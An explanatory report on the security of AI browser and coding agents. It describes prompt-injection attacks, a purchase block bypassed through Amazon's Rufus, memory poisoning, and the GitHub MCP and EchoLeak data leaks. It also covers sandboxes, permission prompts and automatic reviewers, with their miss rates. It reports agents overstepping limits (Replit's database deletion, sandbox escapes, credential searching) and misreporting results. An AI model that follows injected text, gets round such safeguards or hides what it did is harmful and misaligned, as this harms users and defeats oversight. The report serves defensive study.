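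This finding is partly true by definition, since the researchers judged risk mainly by what an agent could read and do. They compared seven products that differ in many ways besides their permissions, rather than varying the permissions of a single product and counting successful attacks. Microsoft, whose browser was among the more restricted ones, partly funded the study through gifts. However, the researchers disclose this, and the design differences are easy to check.

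It is harder to check why an agent has a particular limit. Firefox's limit is built into the browser. In early experiments, Atlas without agent mode sometimes included framed content in its summaries, but later it consistently left it out. Roesner and Kohlbrenner therefore suspected that the limit came from the model's training. The two kinds of limit look the same to a user, but an attacker may be able to bypass a trained limit by prompting the model.

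Some products could also do things few users would expect. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in agent mode could read passwords shown on screen only as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside any page, including frames from other sites, because it is an extension with permission to access every domain. For that reason, Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against using it.

### Working attacks on five products

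Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents, produced the realistic prompt injections that the Washington study lacked. Its researchers presented their work at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on August 5, 2026. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports that they identified more than 20 issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity.

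Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes attacks that begin with an everyday request, such as summarising an inbox or accepting a meeting invitation. The agent reads text an attacker has written and follows it, without any further mistake by the user. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, attributes the differences between products to what each company allowed its agent to reach. The second column of the table follows Bargury's *PleaseFix* (2026).

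| Product | Access that Bargury criticises | What the researchers achieved | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Acting across sites | Messaged all of a user's WhatsApp contacts and placed an Amazon order | Acknowledged the report |
| Claude for Chrome | Running code on any website | Copied a Gmail inbox, shared an entire Google Drive and took over Slack and X accounts | Classed the reports as "informative" |
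| Perplexity Comet | The user's local files | Read private files and took over a password manager | Blocked access to local files |
| Chrome with Gemini | Programs running on the user's own computer | Deleted servers in an Amazon cloud account | Patched every reported flaw |
| Edge with Copilot | Programs running on the user's own computer | Corrupted a database and leaked the browsing history | Left some flaws unpatched |

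These attacks reached beyond other websites to programs on the user's own computer. Many such programs, including databases and developers' tools, accept commands from a browser on the same machine with little checking, because their designers assumed that only the owner could reach them. An attacker who gets an agent to open such a program's page gains the owner's access. Zenity says this led to full control of the computer in Comet's case.

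Zenity has a commercial interest in alarming results. It raised $125 million around the time of the conference, and its page on the attacks ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. SC Media reports that Google patched the flaws and paid the researchers a $1,000 bounty, which is independent support for at least part of the work. But the published accounts describe successes and omit the number of failed attempts, so they show that these attacks are possible but not how likely they are.

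The results are also a poor basis for ranking the products, because accounts of them conflict. SC Media thought that only Gemini in Chrome did well, whereas Gulf News reports that the researchers considered Atlas the best protected. SC Media also says that Zenity couldn't get Gemini to interfere with local files, but Zenity claims on its own page that one attack through Gemini gave control of the whole machine. Copilot's results are surprising because it couldn't act on web pages at all in the Washington tests a few months earlier, so either Microsoft had extended it or the two teams used different settings.

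Google was the only one of the five companies to patch everything Zenity reported. The others told Zenity that they couldn't reproduce a flaw, had seen it before or didn't think it worth fixing. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* found the reported attacks on Atlas and Claude still unpatched in August, although Zenity had notified the two companies between December 2025 and January 2026. According to Gulf News, OpenAI said that it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and that the same protections now cover browsing in the ChatGPT app. Both statements could be true, because training a model to resist injected text makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't block the route it uses.

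Perplexity added a hard block on local files, but Zenity got around it twice by referring to the same files in other ways. SC Media reports that Perplexity has since fixed the problem. Developers who rely on such a block have to anticipate every form that a request for a file can take, which they don't need to do if their product never gives its agent access to files.

The dispute is over whether these are flaws. Bargury himself calls them "design choices, not vulnerabilities", and SecurityWeek points out that the Atlas attack has no easy patch because it relies on the product's intended function of reading web content and acting on it across logged-in sites. A vendor can therefore reject a report as describing intended behaviour, and a critic can agree that the behaviour is intended but still think the design unsafe.

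### Blocking a button without blocking the purchase

One of the Atlas attacks shows that blocking an agent's action does not always prevent the outcome. Zenity's researchers had Atlas put goods in the basket of a logged-in Amazon account and add a new delivery address. When the agent tried to complete the purchase, OpenAI's safeguards stopped it. The agent then asked Rufus, the shopping assistant on Amazon's website, to place the order, and Rufus did. According to Gulf News, Rufus did not have to be manipulated.

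OpenAI's rule recognised and blocked the final step of a purchase, but Amazon's website offered a second way to buy the same goods, by typing a message to its assistant, Rufus. This looked like any other typing, and only Amazon's software turned the message into an order. OpenAI could add a rule about Rufus, but it would then need rules for every other shop with an assistant and for each new way of ordering that a shop might introduce.

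A rule about browser actions can block a harmless click, because the same click can have different effects, as in the invoice example. It can also miss an action that has the forbidden effect, because different actions can lead to the same result, as in the Amazon case. Amazon, like the bank, could apply a rule to the order itself, for instance by asking for a code before accepting a new delivery address.

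A click is weak evidence that a person wanted something to happen. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, an extension that waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks. The extension didn't check whether a person had made the click, so another extension in the same browser could fake one and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had turned on the setting that lets Claude act without asking, they would see nothing.

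### Leaks without a malicious instruction

Browser agents would still break the separation between sites even if they resisted every prompt injection. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure how often agents move data between origins, and found that existing products frequently violate the same-origin policy even when nobody is attacking them.

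A violation in this sense isn't always harmful. A user who asks an agent to copy a flight number from an email into a hotel's booking form wants the data to move between two sites, and an agent that refused would be useless for planning a trip. A violation is harmful when the agent moves more data than the task needs or sends it somewhere the user wouldn't have chosen. Comparing addresses can't distinguish harmful transfers from harmless ones, because both move data from one origin to another.

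Information can also leak through an agent's choices. Suppose an agent sees a hospital appointment in the user's calendar, then searches a travel site only for rooms near that hospital on that date. The travel site could guess the reason, even though the agent copied no text from the calendar. *AgentTell* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks that measures such leaks. In these tasks, no site contains malicious text, nobody asks for the secret, and the same-origin policy stays intact.

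Web pages can also influence an agent through its memory. Several products save past conversations and draw on them later, when the user is visiting a different site. In their tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner used pages on which a fictional Alice named animals she liked. Near the end, they asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it combined answers from pages it had seen earlier. A page with a false statement could have added to that list without giving the agent any instruction.

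The same mixing could do harm when the information matters more. An agent might correctly identify a fake bank website when it first reads the page. When the user asks for the bank's phone number weeks later, the agent may give the fake site's number if its memory has kept the number but not its source. Roesner and Kohlbrenner raise this as a possibility but did not demonstrate it.

Zenity's researchers planted false entries in the browser's history, and agents later treated them as facts about the user. These entries led Gemini to delete the cloud servers and Atlas to give an outsider access to a private code repository. SC Media reports that all the products tested were vulnerable to this kind of attack. The false entries remain until the user clears the history by hand, so an agent can act on them long after anyone would connect the result with a particular website.

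### What each defence gives up

Firefox's approach of withholding access gives the strongest protection of any that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested. But it makes the agent little more capable than a chatbot, since the agent can summarise a page but can't book, buy or reply to anything.

A milder version limits the agent to certain websites. Google's design for Chrome uses "Agent Origin Sets", which are meant to confine the agent to origins related to the user's task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether a malicious page could influence that decision. Anthropic instead blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive categories of site, including banking, so it couldn't pay the 90-pound invoice through the bank's website.

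Restricting which sites an agent can visit also gives little protection on sites that carry text from many people. In Gmail, for example, an attacker's email appears on the same origin as the user's private messages. An agent allowed to use only Gmail can read the malicious email, search the inbox and send a reply without leaving that origin.

The same gap affects proposals to apply the same-origin policy to agents. The security firm Trail of Bits recommends doing so in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). Wang and colleagues did it for BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, and report that their system enforces the policy effectively, keeps the agent useful and slows the browser only a little. But an agent still can't tell from an origin who wrote a particular email. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest recording the source of everything an agent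 reads, which would help if the record could distinguish authors as well as sites.

Website owners could also specify what agents may do on their pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner discuss a research system called ceLLMate, which enforces such policies in the browser. A bank, which knows what the buttons on its own site do, could use it to stop an agent from adding new payees. Web developers would have to write the policies and keep them correct, and the system would not protect sites that have no policy.

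On a permitted site, a developer can have a second model compare each proposed action with the user's goal before the browser carries it out. This check makes every step slower, and text injected into the page can mislead the second model too if its input includes the page. The developer can instead give it only the proposed action, but that may not be enough to determine what a click would do.

Companies also ask users to confirm important actions. Nolan (2025) reports in Fortune that OpenAI's safeguards require confirmation before an agent sends a message or makes a payment. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that confirmation often defeated their simple attacks, but they also cite earlier research in which users failed to notice warnings and grew careless after too many prompts. Zenity reports that its attack on Claude worked even in the mode that asks before acting, and that Atlas sent the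 WhatsApp messages despite controls intended to prevent it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner propose reserving certain actions for real users, through an interface that only the user can operate. This would stop faked clicks from triggering those actions, though the browser would still have to recognise which actions to reserve.

Logging the agent out removes much of the danger, because an agent without logins can't read the user's email or spend the user's money, even if a web page deceives it. It can still compare prices or read reviews, but it can't do most of the tasks people want an agent in their own browser to do. Atlas had a logged-out mode, and in the Washington tests its agent could see a user's personalised pages only after the user switched to logged-in mode. The setting persisted, so a user who logged the agent in for one errand left it logged in for the next.

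Training the model to ignore injected text is the one defence that leaves all the agent's abilities in place, which may be why Bargury describes it as the vendors' main one. It doesn't make the agent less convenient to use, and it stopped the simple attempts against Claude, Comet and Gemini. But it can't guarantee protection. Techlicious reports that OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering. David C took a similar view that month in an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

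The comparison with scams suggests that a small remaining risk might be acceptable for agents, since people bank online despite fraud. But it can also support the opposite view, because banks make fraud tolerable partly by limiting transfers and reversing some of them, and no such limit covers all the accounts a logged-in browser can reach. In the statement Nolan quotes, OpenAI warned that giving an agent wide latitude makes it easier for malicious content to influence it, even with safeguards.

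Roesner and Kohlbrenner go further in their paper and recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. A firm that wanted to use one anyway could give the agent a separate browser logged into only the bank, and ask the bank to limit payments from the account to 100 pounds a day. An attacker who tricked the agent could then cost the firm at most 100 pounds a day and couldn't use the agent to get into the firm's email. But without access to email, the agent would need someone at the firm to find the supplier's invoice and give it the details.

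## A coding agent with a shell and local files

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. Nobody had attacked this agent, unlike the browser agents, which were misled by a stranger's text. The case shows what an agent can do by mistake when it has broad access to programs and data.

The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. He was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from instructions in plain English.

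### The deleted database

Lemkin posted daily about the trial. Tom's Hardware reports that he complained of "rogue changes" and made-up data but still seemed positive about Replit at the end of Day 8. On Day 9 he discovered that the database was gone.

He had given the agent several instructions that should have prevented this, but they were all text in a conversation, and no software enforced them. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told it not to change any code without permission, and SFist (2025) mentions an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. He had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody changes the software.

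Developers normally build and test a program in a development environment and keep the real data in a separate production environment. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. The agent evidently had write access to both environments.

The agent also wrongly claimed that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later wrote that the rollback had worked, though Fortune (2025) describes him as recovering the data manually. According to The Stack, Replit had already documented that a rollback covers database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

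Several news reports quoted the agent's statements that it had "panicked" and made a "catastrophic failure of judgment". These statements are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model generates explanations of its earlier actions the same way it generates any other text. This agent was wrong even about whether the data could be restored.

Masad offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit had begun separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risk to live code. None of these changes depends on the agent following instructions more faithfully. Separate databases remove its access to production data, the planning mode prevents it from acting, and better rollback makes its errors easier to undo.

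The incident is better evidence about the risks of database access than about the risks of shells, because an agent with a narrow tool for editing that one database could have deleted the same records. A shell makes that access harder to remove. Withdrawing the dedicated tool does little if the agent has a shell and can find the database's password in a file, just as ChatGPT has several routes to Google Drive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking anyone, began searching the computer's settings for other credentials.

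Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents, including others in which its agents deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and tried to restructure a production database. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent pursues the user's real goal but goes further than the user would approve. It distinguishes this from an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by assuming that a shared resource is a test copy. It is unclear from published accounts which of these caused the Replit deletion, but the same limits on access would have prevented either.

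### Why a list of commands doesn't contain a shell

Suppose the firm that pays the 90-pound invoice also has a coding agent that may run commands but must never delete customer records. The simplest rule is a list of permitted programs. If the list includes Python, a common programming language, the agent can run any Python program, including one it has just written. The rule checks only the name "python", not what the program will do, so it would allow a program that deletes customer records.

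A list of forbidden programs fails for a similar reason. The firm can block the standard command for deleting files, but many other programs can delete or overwrite a file, and the agent can write its own program to do the same.

A more ambitious rule would have software read each program before it runs and decide whether the program would delete customer records. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no such checker can be right about every possible program. The same is true of checkers for any other property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

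The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Someone could take any program that only does arithmetic and add a final line that deletes the records. The new program would delete the records if the arithmetic finishes, and otherwise would never reach that line. A checker that could always determine whether a program would delete the records could therefore also determine whether the original program finishes, which Turing had shown to be impossible in general.

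The theorem assumes a machine with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle work through every possible state, though this would take far too long for all but the smallest programs. A checker can still block every harmful program by approving only those it can verify as harmless, but it will also refuse many harmless ones.

Both leading coding agents offer something close to this. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a setting in which it automatically runs only read operations known to be safe and asks about the rest, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code has a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. An agent confined to such operations can explain a program or find a bug in it, but it can't test a repair, because testing means running a program that nobody has verified.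 Refusing unverified programs is therefore unusually limiting in programming, where most of the work is writing programs and running them. A payment tool avoids this problem because its arguments are a payee and an amount, not programs.

Rice's theorem also matters less in practice than its generality suggests, since many dangerous commands are short and readable. A command that empties a database is routine on a test copy and disastrous on the live one. The text of the command may be the same in both cases, with the database's address stored elsewhere, so analyzing the command alone can't show which database it will empty. Rules about clicks have the same problem, because the effect of a click depends on which button is under the pointer.

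The theorem applies only to predicting what a program will do. The operating system can block an action without predicting it, because a program must request access each time it opens a file or connects to another computer. The request names a particular file or address, and the operating system can refuse it whichever program made it. Sandboxes work this way.

### Three kinds of control

Claude Code and Codex both combine rules, sandboxes and automatic review, but with different defaults.

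| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Allow, ask about or deny tools and commands | Allow, ask about or forbid commands by their opening words |
| Sandbox | Optional for shell commands | On by default for local commands |
| Automatic review | Default on several plans since August 2026 | Optional |
| What the review covers | Most actions except reading files and editing the project | Only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox |

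Rules require the fewest resources of the three, but they have the weakness just described. OpenAI advises users to permit specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, rather than all use of a language like Python, because broad rules "often erase the very boundary" that its reviewer guards. Even a rule that permits only the test command leaves a gap, because tests are programs and the agent may have written them.

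Many users write the broad rules anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule, so the share of active users who had in effect allowed everything could be almost half or about a quarter.

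When automatic review is on, Claude Code ignores such rules so that the commands still reach the reviewer. Anthropic acknowledges that any list of rules to ignore will be incomplete.

Rules are easier to apply to narrow tools than to a shell. Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool from an MCP server or connected app if the tool's developer has labelled it destructive. This depends on the developer being honest, but a tool that does one thing can at least be labelled accurately. A shell can run both harmless and destructive commands, and the developer would have to give them all the same label.

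### What happens when people approve each command

If no rule settles whether to allow a command, the software can ask the user. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run most commands or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this seemed workable because the typical user was a developer who could read a command and understand the risk.

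Within weeks, users began approving requests without much attention, a pattern called approval fatigue. Anthropic's records showed users approving about 93% of prompts, and its figure from August 2026 is 97%. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate isn't a failure in itself, and a perfectly attentive user might also approve 97% of them.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment to see whether people notice the exceptions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on a coding task, and once per session it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer had allowed.

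The testers probably did worse than developers would at their own jobs, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a deleted file would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic also published the result to justify switching its users to automatic review. The experiment didn't measure how often the testers or the automatic reviewer would block a harmless command.

The trend within the sessions is harder to dismiss. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with repeated requests wearing people down, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the refusal rate was very low even at the start. Even a fresh reviewer often fails to recognise a dangerous command, or doesn't read it.

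People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste or design rather than danger. But a plan, like the question "Pay this supplier 90 pounds?", describes in ordinary language what the agent is going to do, so a person can disagree with it without decoding a command.

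At the opposite extreme, the agent never asks for permission. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. If users find prompts tiresome enough to turn off, the prompts no longer protect them, so the number of prompts affects safety.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts by fixing in advance what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code's shell. Commands inside it can change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. The operating system enforces these limits on every command and any program a command starts, so they apply whether the agent deletes a file with the standard command or with a Python program it has just written.

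The sandbox needs to restrict both file access and network access. If it restricted only file access, an agent could still send whatever it can read to an outside address. If it restricted only network access, an agent could alter the files that the restrictions depend on and then connect to anything.

Codex's default settings are stricter about network access, which stays off until the user enables it. Commands can write only in the workspace, and even there Codex protects the folders that hold the project's version history and Codex's own settings. When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, passwords and other secrets are available during setup but removed before the agent starts work, so it can't misuse them, whatever might lead it to try. Under OpenAI's *Permissions*, users can also define profiles that apply the principle of least privilege by setting different limits on files and network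 addresses for different tasks.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. But if people refuse fewer dangerous commands as prompts pile up, a developer who sees 16 prompts a day instead of 100 may well read them more carefully. Anthropic hasn't published a test of this.

Anthropic describes the sandbox as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability requires configuration and a task that needs the network or the wider computer breaks the isolation. Anthropic also warns that the sandbox covers only shell commands, which a user could miss. Claude Code's built-in file-editing tools and any MCP servers the user has added run outside it. To isolate those as well, the user has to run the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files).

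Complete isolation also makes an agent harder for companies to monitor. Anthropic runs the commands of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, inside a virtual machine, and corporate security teams found that their monitoring software couldn't detect what happened there. Anthropic lets them retrieve logs afterwards, but admits that this isn't the same as monitoring live.

Limiting an agent to approved network addresses has a weakness similar to that of permitting Python. Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic had to approve their address. An outside party showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent send a user's documents to a stranger's account on those servers. The sandbox allowed the transfer because the address was on the approved list. Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants every function available there, and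 it now also checks whose account each request uses. A defence that tracked the documents themselves could have caught the transfer even though the address was approved.

Anthropic places tighter controls on publishing code. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the credentials for the user's code repository stay outside the sandbox, and a separate program receives the agent's requests to publish changes. That program adds the credentials only after checking that the changes are going to the configured branch. The agent has a general-purpose shell inside the sandbox, but it can affect the shared repository only through this program, which works much like a narrow tool.

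The boundary also has to hold against the agent itself. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs.

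### Automatic review

In automatic review, another language model approves commands instead of a person. Anthropic calls its version auto mode and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

Auto mode lets an agent read files and edit the project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands that no narrow rule allows, go to the reviewing model. A quick first check gives only a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower second check reasons through the case before deciding. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user.

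The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the text that tools return. Hiding that text has the same benefit and drawback as hiding web pages from a second model that checks a browser agent. For instance, if an agent cancels a job on a shared computer, the reviewer may be unable to tell where the agent got the job's name. Anthropic also removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer that a deletion is safe.

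Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions by agents its employees were using, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, the system let through 17%, or about nine. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The first check alone missed only 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second check makes the system tolerable to use, but it also lets more dangerous actions through.

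In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to a program) might or might not want the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. The reviewer tended to treat a vague request, or approval of something similar earlier in the session, as consent. A more exact analysis of what a command does wouldn't solve this problem, because it wouldn't show what the user wanted.

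This kind of review has even more trouble when the user has been deceived. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into asking Claude Code to do a task that included sending credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a reviewer that compares actions with the user's wishes would have had little reason to object. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and network addresses the agent could access would reliably have stopped it.

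OpenAI's equivalent works at the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that approves or denies actions for which Codex would otherwise have asked the user. The reviewer checks for data leaks, attempts to find credentials, lasting changes to security settings and destructive actions. It denies the riskiest actions outright and allows other high-risk actions only if the user has sufficiently authorised them. If the review itself fails, the action doesn't run.

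*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) relays OpenAI's report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in testing, approved 99.1% of the requests it received in use, and cut interruptions about 200-fold. Codex approved 99.93% of all the actions the agent tried, including those that never needed review. If both approval rates describe the same sessions, about 8% of actions reached the reviewer and the sandbox handled the rest.

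Anthropic's 17% miss rate and OpenAI's implied 9.7% come from different sets of actions, which each company chose for itself, so they don't show whose reviewer is better. Anthropic's later 89% doesn't mean that its reviewer improved from 83% either, because the commands in the experiment with testers were clearly dangerous, while most of the 52 real ones had looked reasonable to the agent that attempted them.

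Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted records in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. Still, the difference was in the same direction as in the experiment.

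Neither company presents automatic review as sufficient. OpenAI says the review isn't a deterministic guarantee and can't assess actions the agent takes without requesting to cross the boundary. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex inside the sandbox, with approval for unfamiliar internet addresses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include the kind that deleted Lemkin's database.

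### A permitted edit to a permitted file

These controls don't cover the agent's main job, editing the project. A sandbox has to let a coding agent change the project's files, Codex's reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, and Claude Code's doesn't check edits within the project.

Suppose the firm's coding agent maintains the program behind its payment tool, including the line that limits each payment to 100 pounds. A test fails because it tries to pay an invoice for 400 pounds. The agent changes the limit to 1,000, the test passes, and the agent reports that it has fixed the problem. The agent was allowed to edit that file and needed no network access to do it. The sandbox has no information about how much the firm is willing to pay, so it can't distinguish this edit from a correct one.

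The edit does no harm until the firm starts using the new version, and then it weakens the control on every agent that pays invoices. A narrow tool is only as reliable as the process for changing its code. The firm could keep the limit in a file that the coding agent can't write to, as Codex does with its own settings. But if the firm protected every important line in a program this way, the agent would have very little left to edit.

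Anthropic skips these edits because people can review them afterwards in version control, which records each change and can undo it. That is reasonable if someone reads the changes before the software goes into use. A person reading this change would see 100 become 1,000, which is much easier to judge than a long series of shell commands. But this postpones the review, and a developer who approves 97% of prompts may not read a long list of changes much more closely.

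A sandbox would have helped Lemkin only if it had kept the agent out of the production database. If the database's address had been on the approved list and the agent could get the password, the sandbox would have allowed the connection used to delete the data. Separating the databases worked because it put the live data outside the area the agent could access.

### Six agents with shells and email accounts

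Coding agents usually work for one developer, and their changes go through version control. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents with shells run continuously and deal with many people. The researchers set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, messaging and long-term memory. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an unrestricted shell and an email account, and could talk to people on the chat service Discord. Each had an owner, the person in charge of it.

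Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail. The study reports eleven cases in which they succeeded and several in which the agents resisted. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that certain failures can happen under realistic conditions, for which one example is enough. They didn't try to estimate how often agents fail.

In one case, a researcher emailed a fictional password to an agent she didn't own and asked it to keep the password secret. She later asked it to delete the email, but it had no tool for that because nobody had finished setting one up. After she pressed it, the agent looked for alternatives and proposed resetting its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked her to confirm, and she did. The agent then wiped the setup and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message in the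 mailbox on the email provider's website. He had to reinstall the agent's email by hand.

The agent asked for confirmation before a drastic step, as many safety guidelines recommend, but it asked someone with no authority over the account. As in the Replit case, it also misreported the result, this time by claiming a deletion that hadn't happened.

In another case, a researcher asked an agent to put a timestamp in a file and watch whether the file went out of date. The agent wrote two small programs, started them in the background and said the setup was complete. Neither program had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down later, but it left the two it had started running. The routine request had permanently changed the owner's server, and the owner would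 have had no reason to look for the change from reading the conversation.

The virtual machines kept both failures from affecting the researchers' own computers. Inside the virtual machines, the agents could still do anything a shell allowed, and they damaged things they needed for their work.

The lost email setup also suggests that removing narrow tools while leaving a shell in place can be risky. The researcher asked the agent to delete a single message, but it had no tool for that, so it used the shell to wipe the whole setup, which did not delete the message.

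## When a narrow tool reads open content

In May 2025, researchers led an agent to publish a user's private information through GitHub's MCP server, which looks like a good example of a narrow tool. The server offers a fixed list of operations on code projects (repositories), and Stein's labelling instructions give GitHub's API as an example of a constrained environment. The agent didn't need a browser or a shell, and every request it made was a valid call to a listed operation.

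### Private information in a public pull request

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the demonstration. The researchers used a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, so the researchers opened one containing instructions for an agent. The account's owner then asked Claude Opus 4, connected to GitHub's server through the Claude Desktop app, to look at the open issues.

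The agent read the issue and copied information from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed change to a project) in the public repository, where anyone could see it. It disclosed the owner's salary, a plan to move to South America, and details of private projects. An attacker would have needed no access to the private repositories, because the agent used the owner's access, much as Hardy's compiler used the company's access.

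Invariant Labs says the server's code had no flaw, and argues that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server alone. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers think careful checking would prevent the leak, but suspect that many users choose to "always allow" the calls. A request to open a pull request is easier to understand than a click at (640, 410), but the user would still have to read the whole proposed text to notice a salary in it.

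A company that sells tools for detecting such attacks ran this demonstration on an account its researchers had prepared. The demonstration shows that the leak is possible with a capable model, but not how often an attempt would succeed.

### A leak that needed no click

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's documents, had a similar weakness. Aim Security found it, named it EchoLeak, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the details became public in June.

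The EchoLeak attack began with an ordinary email from outside the company. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow the email's instructions. Copilot worked with the employee's access, which covered their mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history, according to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained the stolen data, and the employee's software sent that address out when it tried to load the image. The employee had to use Copilot at some point but didn't have to click on anything.

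Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot couldn't send emails and that only authenticated employees could query it. A reviewer of its tool list would have found no tool for sending data to a stranger, but the data escaped through the way the software displayed an answer. Copilot barely counts as an agent here, since it only retrieved documents and wrote a reply.

Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links and a restriction on where images could load from. The researchers got past all three. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

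### A narrow interface doesn't limit the text

The GitHub tool and the payment tool both have a short list of operations, each with a schema, but the GitHub case differs in two ways.

The operator can list every acceptable value for the payment tool's arguments. A pull request also has structured arguments, such as the repository name, but its description can contain any text. The schema includes a field for the description but doesn't limit what the field contains. Tools can also return any text. A call to read an issue may need only a repository name and an issue number, but it returns whatever somebody wrote in the issue.

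The harm also depends on a combination of calls. It is routine for the owner of a private repository to read its files, or to open a pull request in a public repository. A rule that applies to one call at a time, like the 100-pound limit, would allow both.

An interface can therefore be narrow while the content passing through it is open. Interface and content vary independently, as the following examples show.

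| | Only trusted people write the content | Strangers can write the content |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow interface | Payment tool that returns a confirmation | GitHub's server reading public issues |
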